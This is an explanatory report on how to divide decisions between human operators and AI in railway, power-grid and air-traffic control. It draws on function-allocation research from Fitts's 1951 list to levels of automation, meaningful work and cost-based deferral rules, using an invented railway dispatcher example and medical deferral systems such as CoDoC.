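# Allocating Decisions Between Humans and AI: Ability, Performance and Meaningful Work

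## What function allocation is and why meaningfulness entered it

Function allocation is the step in system design that settles which parts of the work people will do and which parts machines will do. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have written about it since the middle of the twentieth century. AI has reopened the subject because software can now take over much of the decision-making as well as the calculation. A poor split wastes time or money in an office, but it can kill people in the control rooms of critical infrastructure. Researchers who work on railways, power grids and air traffic have argued that the usual way of dividing the work fails to consider whether operators find their remaining work meaningful.

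A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described without saying who or what does it. For example, "predict which trains will be late" is a function, and assigning it to the dispatcher is an allocation. The operator is the person who runs the system, such as a train dispatcher, a grid engineer or an air traffic controller.

### A blocked track

In an invented example, a railway dispatcher is working an evening shift when, at 17:10, a tree falls across one of the two tracks between two stations. The fourteen trains due on that stretch within the hour now have to share the other track. The dispatcher can slow a train, hold it, reroute it or change its platform, and each choice changes what is possible for the trains behind. Nobody knows how long it will take to clear the tree. At 17:22 a freight train will pass the last junction where it can be diverted. Arranging the diversion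 takes five minutes, so the dispatcher has to decide by 17:17.

In those few minutes, someone or something has to notice the blockage, estimate how long it will last, work out which trains will get in each other's way, come up with plans, compare them, pick one and tell the drivers and stations. Function allocation means deciding who or what performs each of these functions. A function can also be shared, as when software drafts plans and the dispatcher adds others.

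The 17:17 limit is an example of what Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call the last time to decide. It is the deadline by which an action must take effect, minus the time the action needs. Their article introduces the term for power grids. It came out of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that brings together AI researchers, psychologists and the companies that run the networks. An overloaded power line heats up and expands, and if nobody relieves it in time, it disconnects automatically. Grid engineers can reroute the current, change how much each power station produces, limit consumption or draw on batteries. They look for a remedy largely by hand and check it in a simulator. Their forecasts of demand, wind and sun may be wrong, and they also have to plan for the loss of another part of the grid.

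Air traffic supervisors face a similar decision when they divide airspace into sectors. A supervisor splits a sector when traffic would overload its controller, and merges sectors when traffic thins or staff run short. Supervisors may have an hour or two to decide when the cause is a planned military exercise, but only minutes when a controller falls ill. According to Mussi and colleagues, they do this without an integrated decision-support tool.

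The three settings differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Railway signalling works independently of rescheduling, so, according to the article, a rescheduling decision cannot create a safety-critical situation. A bad plan strands passengers but does not cause a collision. On a power grid, an engineer who trusts a wrong recommendation and neglects a congested line may set off cascading failures and a widespread blackout. In air traffic control, too many aircraft in one sector raise the risk of a critical event. The dispatcher's work is therefore a good example of how to divide a decision, but the consequences of dividing it badly are milder there than in the other two settings.

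### Allocation by ability

The traditional rule is to give each function to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024), a paper on teams of people and autonomous systems, describes function allocation as traditionally based on what humans and machines are good at. The best-known guide for comparing the two is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up in 1951.

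The rule is easy to defend, since giving a function to the weaker performer seems likely to cause errors. In the dispatcher's case, it would probably assign software to work out how fourteen trains could share one track, because software can try thousands of orders in the time a person needs for one. It might leave the choice between plans to the dispatcher, who knows things that aren't in any database. But the rule allocates each function separately, without regard to the overall job this leaves the dispatcher. With good enough software, the dispatcher might be left watching a screen, approving plans and telephoning stations, even though every allocation had followed the rule correctly.

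Designers have often taken less care than ability-based allocation requires. Parker and Grote (2020) recount in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* that the early aim was to automate as much as possible and give people whatever monitoring tasks the technology could not perform. This is leftover allocation, which differs from ability-based allocation because designers do not consider whether people are good at the remaining tasks. The difference shrinks in practice as machines improve, because the more functions machines do better, the more ability-based allocation also leaves people with a remainder.

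The main argument of the work psychologists Parker and Grote is that a technology does not by itself determine the job around it. They cite Stephen Barley's 1986 study of two hospitals that introduced CT scanners. At one, the technologists who ran the machines gained standing and influence, while at the other the radiologists, the doctors who interpret the scans, stayed at the centre of the work. If the same kind of machine can leave people with different jobs, then somebody is choosing the job, knowingly or not, and it makes sense to ask what a good choice would be.

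### The added criterion

Mussi and colleagues suggest that allocation should depend on more than people's abilities and performance, because "functions allocated to humans need to be perceived as meaningful". They conclude that a designer must consider why a person performs a task, as well as what the task is and how the person carries it out. Whenever the AI gives the operator information or requests it, the operator should be able to see the purpose.

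Suppose the rescheduling software asks the dispatcher to confirm platform 4 for a delayed train. The dispatcher knows the "what" (confirm the platform) and the "how" (click). If the software also shows that its latest report, from this morning, lists the platform's lift as out of order, the dispatcher can see why the question needs a person who can ring the station. Without that information, confirming the platform is just a chore. According to the article, people also find work meaningful when they understand how their activities fit together with those of others, including the AI's.

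Allocation still begins with the familiar comparison of abilities. In its thesis on function allocation, the same article gives AI the tasks that call for speed and precision and keeps for humans the decisions that call for judgment, ethical consideration and awareness of the situation. It then adds the requirement that the functions given to a person combine into a "psychologically sensible role". Enjoying the work would not entitle a dispatcher to compute all fourteen train paths by hand. The researchers also accept that full automation may be desirable for certain tasks, and they apply their condition where a person still has a critical part to play.

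The article states the condition in two ways that are not equivalent. The first requires people to perceive each function as meaningful, and the second requires the functions to add up to a sensible role. Taken literally, the first would rule out almost any real job, since dispatchers, for example, also have to log the cause of every delay. The second allows a dull function if it belongs to a role worth having. It can also reject a set of functions that are each interesting but that no one could combine in a single shift. The second version is more usable, and this report uses "meaning-based criterion" to mean that the functions given to a person must form a role that this person experiences as meaningful.

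A later paper from the same project specifies when to apply the criterion during design. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) first analyse the existing task, then design the human role and revise it until it is psychologically acceptable, and only then turn to the interface. They argue that a good interface cannot make up for a role that a person is unable to perform.

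### Where the claim comes from

The argument first appeared a year earlier, under the heading of motivation, in a project report by Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*. The wording is nearly the same, with "task" in place of "function". They start from the observation that people often avoid computer tools and distrust algorithms, so a railway that installs an AI cannot count on its dispatchers to engage with it. They argue that many decision-support systems make this worse by giving operators finished recommendations to monitor instead of an essential part in the decision. Monitoring is monotonous and tiring, and operators who lose interest study the AI's information less closely, so they are less likely to learn when to trust it or to anticipate problems.

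Meaningfulness thus matters in this argument partly as a means to safety. Meaningful work is supposed to sustain motivation, which in turn sustains attention and so prevents errors. Each link is a factual claim that could turn out to be weak. The 2025 article is a perspective piece that argues for these links but reports no experiment of its own to test them.

It cites two earlier works in support. For the sentence about functions that people must perceive as meaningful, it cites a 2022 conference paper by Shadan Sadeghian and Marc Hassenzahl, who study human-computer interaction at the University of Siegen. According to the university's profile *Prof. Dr. Shadan Sadeghian*, 104 knowledge workers, including programmers and scientists, judged a fictional scenario about organising a meeting, and for some of them an AI took over part of the tasks. Most respondents thought it important to do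 the meaningful tasks themselves. This finding is directly relevant to how people want to share work with an AI, but much less relevant to control rooms, because the scenario involved no risk of injury and no decisions that had to be made within minutes.

On the psychologically sensible role, Mussi and colleagues cite the other work, a review by Parker and Grote printed in 2022, for the point that people commit themselves to a role only if they experience it as meaningful. The review is closer to the dispatcher's work. It draws on decades of research into job design, reports that autonomy at work increases both meaning and motivation, and names railway operations among the places where automation has turned active, skilled work into mostly passive monitoring. However, it covers work in general and does not test any rule for dividing decisions between a person and an AI.

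The two lines of work are also less independent than they look. *KOMPASS* (Grote, Ryser and colleagues, 2000) set out a method for "complementary function allocation" in automated work systems. Gudela Grote later wrote the review with Sharon Parker. Toni Wäfler, who also helped write the method, co-wrote the 2025 article. The idea therefore predates the current generation of AI, and some of the agreement between the sources reflects a shared school of thought.

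### What "meaningful" refers to

Experienced meaningfulness is a worker's sense that the work is significant and worth doing. The term comes from the Job Characteristics Model, a 1976 theory by Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham that links five features of a job to motivation. Mussi and colleagues state explicitly in their 2024 position paper that this experience is the user's, not the developer's. A design team therefore cannot establish that a role is meaningful by agreeing that it looks interesting.

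Job satisfaction is broader than meaningfulness. In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), who interviewed 24 employees in IT, services and health care, treat satisfaction as depending on both the meaningfulness of a job and its decency, roughly meaning acceptable pay, hours and conditions. A dispatcher with a good salary and a quiet desk may be satisfied enough while finding the work empty, and a survey of satisfaction alone would miss this.

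A job's value to society is also different from how worthwhile the work feels to the person doing it. Few people doubt that a country needs trains and electricity, but an operator who spends the night approving plans may feel that the approvals contribute nothing to either. This feeling can vary between tasks in the same job, which is why Ghia (2026) had 202 workers rate how pointless 171 workplace tasks seemed, rather than rate whole occupations.

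Meaningfulness in this sense is most likely to be confused with "meaningful human control", an expression that Mussi and colleagues also use. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, traces the expression to the debate over lethal autonomous weapons. Critics feared, among other things, that no one could be held responsible for what the weapons did. The usual reply was to keep a human "in the loop". But a person supervising a system that runs far too fast to follow has very little control over it, so writers on the subject began to demand that the control be meaningful.

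In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this demand into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system, including the people and institutions around the software, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation. Tracing requires at least one person to be able to understand what the system can do and to appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not have been enough to satisfy tracing, because the responsible person must also have the right training and the technology must make it feasible for them to act on that responsibility.

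Neither condition mentions what the work is like for the person doing it, and a job can have either kind of meaningfulness without the other. A dispatcher who understands the software, has time to stop any plan and accepts responsibility for the outcome may well satisfy tracing, yet be bored throughout the shift and not experience the work as meaningful. Another dispatcher, who spends the evening absorbed in building plans without knowing that a central system overrides most of them, experiences the work as meaningful but lacks control.

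### Three allocations for the dispatcher

The invented railway is considering three ways of bringing AI into the dispatcher's job. Under Allocation A, the AI recommends a complete plan and the dispatcher approves or rejects it. Under Allocation B, the dispatcher proposes plans and the AI gives evidence for and against each. Zinsli and colleagues illustrate this arrangement with a fictitious company that plans heating and ventilation systems. Under Allocation C, the dispatcher sets priorities and directs several small AI functions that carry out bounded steps, which is close to the role of "director" that Mussi and colleagues propose for operators. The software might calculate the same fourteen train paths under all three allocations, but the dispatcher keeps different functions in each.

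## Listing the functions and comparing human and machine abilities

### Describing the work as people do it

A design team has to find out what the dispatcher's work consists of before dividing it, and the railway's rule book is a poor guide. In the invented railway, the rule book requires dispatchers to get an estimate of the repair time from the maintenance centre. In practice they ring the crew leader at the site, because they have learned that the centre's first estimate is nearly always two hours. A team that relied on the rule book would build software to fetch the centre's estimate, and dispatchers would no longer get the crew leader's better one.

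For this reason Zinsli and colleagues recommend watching experienced people at work and interviewing them. The analysts first decide where the task begins and ends, which also tells them whom to involve. They then ask what the task is for, which subtasks it requires, how people carry these out and how they work with others in the organisation. An observer will see the dispatcher ring the crew leader but may not understand why. The dispatcher can explain this in an interview, though people often leave out steps they do without thinking. Rare events are difficult to study either way. A major disruption may not happen during the week of observation, so the analysts may have to go through past cases with the people who handled them.

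Hierarchical task analysis is a common way to organize this material. The analyst starts with an overall goal, breaks it into smaller goals and then into operations, and adds plans for when and in what order people perform them. The dispatcher's overall goal might be to keep trains moving past the fallen tree. A smaller goal is to know when the track will reopen, and one operation for achieving it is ringing the crew leader. The plan might be to ring again if fifteen minutes pass without news.

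*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) pointed out that there can be more than one valid way to divide a system into functions. The choice limits what designers can allocate later. If "deal with the disruption" is left as one function, they can only automate all of it or none of it. If they divide the work into single mouse clicks, nobody can see what job a person would have.

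Zinsli and colleagues summarise the analysis in a table with one entry for each subtask, even if the subtask recurs. The entries need not follow the order of events. The following table covers the dispatcher's work before the railway introduces any AI. All the details are fictional.

| Function | Goal | Knowledge it takes | How dispatchers learn it | Organisational setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
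| Detect the disruption | Know which track is out of use | Which alarms and reports to trust | Shifts beside an experienced colleague | Drivers and signallers report in |
| Estimate its length | Have a working time for reopening | How fast local crews work, which roads reach the site | Comparing old estimates with what happened | Crew leader at the site |
| Predict conflicts | Know which trains will need the same track | Timetable, running times, gradients | Daily work with the timetable | Neighbouring control areas send arrival times |
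| Develop plans | Find workable orders, holds and diversions | Junctions, platform lengths, earlier solutions | Building plans and hearing colleagues' comments | Train companies state limits on crews |
| Choose a plan | Commit to one plan before the last time to decide | Who would miss a connection and what it would cost them | Complaints and reviews afterwards | Priority rules, with a shift manager for exceptions |
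| Carry out and adjust | Get everyone working to the same plan | Whom to tell first, and what they will ask | Calls that went badly | Drivers and station staff |

Designers can easily neglect the column on learning. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, found an example at American control centres that had new boards for tracking flights. In most of the centres, the assistant could not see from his place what the controller was doing. Assistants had been learning the controller's job by helping with it, and they learned much less with the new boards. The psychologists expected that the aviation authority might soon have to set up special schools. Designers who listed functions such as "track flights" and "coordinate with the assistant" would still have needed to ask about learning to discover that the old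 boards also helped train future controllers.

Zinsli and colleagues also advise analysts to decide early how they will judge the new role, because they have to collect the necessary information at this stage. The meaning-based criterion requires knowing which functions the dispatchers consider worth doing, which the dispatcher's table does not record. "Carry out and adjust" looks like a string of routine calls, and an engineer would probably mark it for automation. The dispatchers may see it differently if these are the calls in which they arrange help for a passenger who cannot use the stairs. To find out, a railway has to ask them before it changes the work, while they can still speak from experience.

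### The list of 1951

Once the functions are listed, the traditional next step is to compare what people and machines do well. This step takes its form from a list that fills less than a page of Fitts and colleagues' report. Ten psychologists wrote the report for the board developing the United States' future air navigation system, and the list was their attempt at a general answer to what controllers and pilots should still do. Later writers nicknamed the approach "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at".

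The list has eleven entries. Six are abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the time:

- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts
- reasoning inductively, that is, from particular cases to a general principle
- exercising judgment

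The five entries for machines are responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

Measurements supported some entries. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have reacted much faster. For other entries the psychologists had little evidence, and they admitted that some of their statements were hardly better than informed opinion. They suspected, for instance, that people cope better than machines with overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and people who knew the field thought human switchboard operators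 would have put at least some calls through. The psychologists also attached a warning to the whole comparison that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

The list is clear about who should perform some functions in the dispatcher's table and vague about others. Predicting conflicts among fourteen trains is computation, so it goes to a machine. Estimating how long the crew will need takes judgment and recall of similar cases, so in 1951 it would have gone to a person. Developing plans requires both deduction, a machine strength, to check whether a plan is feasible and improvisation, a human strength, to think of an unusual one. Most of the dispatcher's functions need abilities from both columns, and the list has no rule for assigning them.

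The report is less one-sided than the list. In the same chapter, Fitts and colleagues recommended that human tasks provide activity and be "intrinsically interesting", because people would otherwise become less efficient. They doubted that people could watch automatic equipment for long periods and suggested that machines monitor people instead. Their example of a sound division was the railways, which had long ago made people responsible for keeping traffic moving and given machines most of the responsibility for preventing collisions. The dispatcher's railway still works this way.

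So the idea that a person's functions must form a decent job is as old as the list. It is not quite the same as the meaning-based criterion, because its purpose in 1951 was efficiency and a task can be interesting without seeming worth doing. But advocates of that criterion are restoring an old idea to function allocation more than adding a new one. The requirement had little chance of surviving in practice because later textbooks reprinted the list's eleven entries, and it was not one of them.

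### Are people and machines comparable?

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. Two engineers had just complained that a decade of research had brought the field no closer to a method than Fitts's list had, and Jordan wanted to explain why. He did not dispute the facts in such lists, but he argued that comparing a person with a machine requires describing both in the same terms, and that the only terms available are engineering ones such as speed, force and accuracy. Once someone has described a function that precisely, an engineer can build a machine for it, and the machine will eventually do it better, so the comparison always ends with the person being removed.

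Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary. He argued that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should look for ways each can make up for what the other lacks. For the dispatcher, this might mean software that checks every plan for conflicts, including plans no programmer would have thought of.

This is a useful change of question, but it does not settle who predicts the conflicts or who chooses the plan. To decide that, designers still need some idea of what people and machines are each good at. "Complementary" is also a loose word here, because a person and a machine can differ and still do no better together than the better of the two would alone. To do better, they have to make their mistakes on different cases, which a railway can measure.

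Pulliam and colleagues kept the comparison but repaired one of its flaws. The list treats ability as a contest, so that whatever people do badly, a machine must do well. They pointed out that some tasks suit both, such as slowly sorting objects by size, and that others suit neither. They therefore gave each function two ratings, one for how well a person would perform it and one for how well a machine would. Plotted against each other, the ratings form a square that the researchers call a decision matrix:

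- If a machine would perform unacceptably, the function goes to a person, and the reverse holds if a person would.
- If both would perform unacceptably, designers should rethink the function or include it only as a last resort. Flying an aircraft was in this corner in the early days of aviation.
- If both are acceptable and one is much better, the better one normally gets the function.
- If both are acceptable and close to each other, other considerations can decide, including cost, experience with proven designs and what workers prefer.

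The matrix classifies one of the dispatcher's most important functions differently from the 1951 list. To choose a plan, the dispatcher must weigh a missed connection against a late freight train and a crew that will exceed its hours. On the 1951 list, this is judgment and belongs to people. Pulliam and colleagues give weighing several values at once as an example of a task that neither people nor machines are well suited to. If they are right, giving this function to the dispatcher cannot be justified on the grounds that people do it well.

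The matrix also leaves room for the meaning-based criterion. Where people and machines perform about equally, giving the dispatcher a better role sacrifices little performance. How often that happens depends on where one draws the matrix's borders, for which the researchers deliberately gave no numbers. Both ratings combine many variables, and the researchers found almost no performance data for mental work, so the method relies on expert judgment. Two experts could rate the same function differently, and the matrix would not show which was wrong.

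*The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, a shorter account of the same work by Price and Pulliam, describes the order of the steps. Designers begin with the functions that must be automated because regulations demand it, the place is too dangerous for people, or events move too fast for them. They also reserve for people the functions that involve developing strategies or assigning meaning or value to events. They divide the remaining functions on a best-choice basis and then test the result, asking among other things whether operators will feel supported and important and whether the job is coherent. These questions come very close to the meaning-based criterion. Pulliam and colleagues likewise end their evaluation of a new design with a question about job satisfaction, but they omit it when they assess an existing control room.

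It is hard to say how much such methods improve real systems, because few people had used them. Price and Pulliam's company searched the histories of recent American military procurements, where regulations required an allocation of functions, and found no case in which designers had allocated functions systematically across a whole system.

### Stages and levels

Both the list and the matrix lead designers towards a yes-or-no answer for each function. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) ask instead which kinds of function designers should automate and to what extent. They distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

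This position is called the level of automation. The best-known scale, from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the operator.

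The table below adds the stages to the dispatcher's functions and sets them beside the answers from the 1951 list.

| Function | Stage | Better performer by the 1951 list |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the disruption | Acquiring information | Machine for routine signals, person for odd ones |
| Estimate its length | Analysing information | Person |
| Predict conflicts | Analysing information | Machine |
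| Develop plans | Selecting a decision | Both |
| Choose a plan | Selecting a decision | Person |
| Carry out and adjust | Carrying out the action | Machine for standard messages, person for exceptions |

Stages and levels make it easier to describe how the railway's three options differ. Under Allocation A, in which the AI recommends a complete plan, automation is high in the analysis stage and reaches level 5 in the decision stage, assuming that approving the plan also sends it out. Under Allocation B, the dispatcher develops the plans, and the AI's work on them is mostly analysis. Under Allocation C, the level varies by decision. Platform changes might run at level 6, for example, while the decision to hold a connecting train stays at level 1.

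The levels are less helpful for choosing among these options. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 123 publications for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where they work. They found that the literature overwhelmingly favours moderate automation, at about levels 5 and 6, to keep operators skilled and aware of the situation. Allocation A looks like a good choice by that standard, but the publications also tend to insist that people keep authority over decisions and leave detection and other simpler mental work to the machine. Under Allocation A, the dispatcher has the authority, but the AI does nearly all the thinking that leads to the decision. Level 5 also doesn't distinguish a dispatcher who studies each plan for three minutes from one who clicks "approve" after three seconds.

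Researchers have also questioned whether the scheme describes real control rooms. In a reply to a commentary by the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of stages and levels may not capture how operators behave in complex systems, in which case the models' predictions don't match what people observe in practice. Both sides want research to shift from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. For the railway, a level is therefore a convenient label for a design, but evidence about how dispatchers will perform has to come from elsewhere.

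Levels can also change over time. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly experiment in which a robot took over more of the tasks whenever its human partner slowed down or made too many errors, and gave them back when the partner recovered. Nearly all the publications they reviewed on keeping people involved favor such changing allocations over fixed ones. A rule for passing individual cases between an AI and a person is another allocation of this kind.

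### Automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002) make a more radical criticism, that all these methods misunderstand what automation does. They argue that when a machine takes over a function from a person, other parts of the work change too. Automation "transforms human practice", in their words, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods would therefore ask how people and machines can "get along together" instead of who does what.

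For example, suppose the railway automates only one function in the dispatcher's table, the prediction of conflicts, which every method in this section would give to a machine. The dispatcher keeps the other five functions but gains a new one, judging whether to believe the predictions. The dispatcher has to learn that they are too optimistic for heavy freight trains in wet weather. Working out the conflicts also had a side effect that the table did not record. It gave the dispatcher a picture of where all the trains were, which the dispatcher used to develop plans. Now the dispatcher must get that picture from the screen or plan without it.

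*The ironies of human factors* (2025), published on Dekker's website, extends the criticism to Fitts's whole programme. According to the article, human engineering tried from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them to, through training, design and automation. The 1951 report supports this reading only in part. It treats the controller as a link in a communication system, with a measurable capacity. But in his foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, wrote that engineers should make machines for people rather than force people to fit machines. He also passed on a reviewer's warning against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour.

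The list also has defenders, who can point out that the report anticipated much of the later criticism. Fitts and colleagues doubted that a person could take over from a failed machine without having followed the traffic beforehand. They also warned that a pilot who relies on automatic landing equipment may lose the skill of landing by hand. Defenders can also argue that the list fits what engineers have actually done since 1951, which is to automate the functions in which machines were clearly better. The list is also more definite than the advice to "make them get along," which is good advice but doesn't help an engineer decide whether software should predict the conflicts.

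These arguments defend the list better as a description than as a guide. Industry may well have automated whatever machines did better, but that doesn't show that the resulting jobs were good or even safe. Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. The report's foresight also doesn't help a designer who uses only the list's eleven entries.

Dekker and Woods are more convincing about what automation does than about what designers should stop doing. Parasuraman and colleagues start from nearly the same premise, that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it, but conclude that designers need a better way of allocating functions. They propose judging an allocation mainly by its effects on the workload, situation awareness and skills of the people involved, and on their tendency to trust the machine too much. A designer can accept that automation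 transforms the work and still compare abilities, if the comparison serves to rule out bad allocations and the analysts redo the table of functions for the job as it would be after automation. The railway would then list "judge whether to believe the predictions" as a function before it bought the software.

### When machines improve

The entries in the list are also dated. Fitts and colleagues wrote in 1951 that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning consists largely of deriving general patterns from particular examples. It also gets around Jordan's argument. He assumed that engineers must describe a function exactly before they can automate it, which left people with the functions that nobody could describe. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and this tacit knowledge was long a barrier to automation.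 A system that learns from examples does not need anyone to put the knowledge into words. The railway could train one on past disruptions and their outcomes without finding out how experienced dispatchers arrive at their estimates.

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the simple contrast between human and machine strengths may have no role in future allocation decisions. Few of the publications they reviewed mention Fitts's list by name, but many still divide work along its lines. Most of these leave decisions to people, which the reviewers explain by saying that machines cannot yet develop judgment and expertise. That explanation would no longer hold if measurements showed that machines can.

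"Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in the journal *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

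Diagnosis uses most of the abilities that the 1951 list reserves for people. A doctor has to recall relevant facts from a large store, recognise a pattern and judge a case that resembles earlier ones without matching any of them. The very hard cases are weaker evidence, because a generalist seldom sees such patients and would normally refer them to a specialist. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and there the gap was still 33 percentage points. But a simulated case has a patient who answers questions and a correct diagnosis that someone already knows. In a real emergency department, the doctor also has to notice when a patient is hiding something and decide with the patient what to do. The study shows that needing judgment is no longer a sufficient reason to give a function to a person, although it doesn't show how well AI would reschedule trains.

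Zinsli and colleagues nevertheless assume that people and AI have qualitatively different strengths that complement each other. Toni Wäfler, a member of that group, defended this assumption in 2021. He conceded that its old version had failed, because machines had learned to handle the ill-defined problems that were once a human speciality. He argued that sense-making still set people apart, meaning that they understand what a situation is about and what matters in it. This takes common sense, background knowledge and an idea of what other people think and want. When software suggests a treatment, for example, someone has to interpret the suggestion in light of the patient's circumstances and needs. He added that a machine pursues the objective it is given without relating it to wider values. Complying with law and ethics depends on negotiation between people, and the outcome must remain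 open to challenge.

Part of Wäfler's argument concerns abilities, namely common sense and background knowledge. Whether machines lack these is a factual question whose answer may change, and Wäfler answered it before the current generation of AI systems existed. A result such as Microsoft's does not refute him, because a system can diagnose an illness correctly without understanding what the illness means to the patient. But the result should make designers reluctant to assume that the remaining differences between humans and machines are permanent, or large enough to matter in a particular job.

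The point about negotiation does not depend on ability. Suppose the dispatcher can hold the last train of the evening for forty hospital workers on their way to the night shift, but doing so would make three hundred other passengers late. Software might predict the consequences of both choices more accurately than any dispatcher, and might even predict which choice the passengers would vote for. People could still reasonably want the decision to come from someone who has to answer for it and whom they can persuade to decide differently next time. That person need not be the dispatcher, since the railway's management could write a priority rule in advance and have software apply it.

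Some of the dispatcher's other advantages come mostly from access to information rather than talent. The crew leader phones a dispatcher he knows and tells him that the saw has broken. Without that call, an AI would give a worse estimate of how long the disruption will last, however well it reasoned. Fitts and colleagues held that, other things being equal, the best-informed party should make the decision. This creates a problem for designers, because the dispatcher's advantage is easy to remove. If the crew starts reporting its progress through an app, the software receives the news about the saw as soon as the dispatcher does, and the machine may become better at estimating the length of the disruption.

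## Dividing cases by measured performance

The 1951 list and its successors assign each whole function to a person, a machine or both. But the same software may plan well around a broken-down train and badly when a tree blocks the line on the night of a cup final. If designers can measure how people and an AI perform on different kinds of cases, they can divide the cases instead. The AI then chooses the plan for some disruptions and the dispatcher for the rest. This still allocates decisions by ability, but it relies on measured error rates rather than general statements about what people and machines do well.

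### The deferral rule

Deferral is a rule by which an AI system passes some cases to a person. A simple version compares expected costs. The system passes a case to the person when:

*(person's chance of error × cost of an error) + cost of the person's time < AI's chance of error × cost of an error*

A person should take a case if the errors they would prevent cost more than their time. This comparison uses the chances of error for similar cases, not averages over all cases.

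Suppose a wrong plan costs the invented railway €2,000 in compensation and overtime, and the dispatcher's time costs €50 per disruption. In unusual disruptions, the AI is wrong 30% of the time and the dispatcher 15%. Leaving such a case to the AI has an expected cost of €600. Giving it to the dispatcher has an expected cost of €350 (€300 for errors and €50 for time), so the dispatcher should take it. On a night with three other disruptions, handling this one delays the others, which might raise the cost of the dispatcher's time to €400. Giving the case to the dispatcher would then cost €700, so the AI should keep it.

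When errors are very expensive, the cost of time hardly matters, and the rule gives the person nearly every case where the person is even slightly more reliable. It also keeps the person out of cases where the AI is more reliable, however much is at stake. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) recommends human oversight for all high-risk tasks. It argues that even where the AI is better on average, people can help prevent rare errors with very serious consequences. The formula can allow for this if designers enter a higher cost for such errors, but they also need to know how often the errors happen. A mistake the AI makes once in 10,000 cases will probably not show up in a test on 1,000.

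To estimate the error rates, a railway needs past cases for which it knows what the AI would have done, what the dispatcher did and what the right answer was. The right answer is the hardest to get, because once a dispatcher has held the freight train, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had gone first. The railway would have to rely on a simulator. A biopsy can settle whether a patient had cancer, which helps explain why much of the best evidence on deferral comes from medicine.

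### A thousand disruptions

The invented railway has tested its software and its dispatchers on 1,000 past disruptions:

| Kind of disruption | Cases | AI right | Dispatcher right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 768 (96%) | 720 (90%) |
| Unusual | 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 908 | 890 |

If the railway had to give every case to one of them, it would choose the AI, which gets 18 more right. But if the AI handles the routine disruptions and the dispatcher handles the unusual ones, together they get 768 + 170 = 938 right. That is 30 more than the AI alone, and it cuts wrong plans by about a third, from 92 to 62.

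This assumes that the railway can tell at 17:10 which kind of disruption it has. Suppose it wrongly sends 10% of the routine disruptions to the dispatcher and 20% of the unusual ones to the AI. The dispatcher solves about five fewer of the 80 misdirected routine cases than the AI would have, and the AI solves six fewer of the 40 unusual ones than the dispatcher would have. The total falls to about 927, so the sorting errors remove more than a third of the gain.

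Mistakes in sorting routine cases add up quickly because routine cases are so common. If half the routine disruptions went to the dispatcher, and the AI still kept 20% of the unusual ones, the total would be 908, the same as for the AI alone. A railway considering deferral therefore has to measure both how well it can sort cases and how well the AI and the dispatcher solve them.

### Sorting by confidence: CoDoC

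Cases can be sorted by the AI's own confidence. Google researchers did this in CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system for medical images published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the article, describes how it works. A diagnostic AI scores each image for how likely disease is. A second, much simpler program uses only this score to either accept the AI's diagnosis or pass the image to clinicians, who read it without the AI.

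The second program learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis in past cases. For each score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the AI did better on images with similar scores. The designers can set how much a missed cancer counts compared with a false alarm. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), the AI typically decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between.

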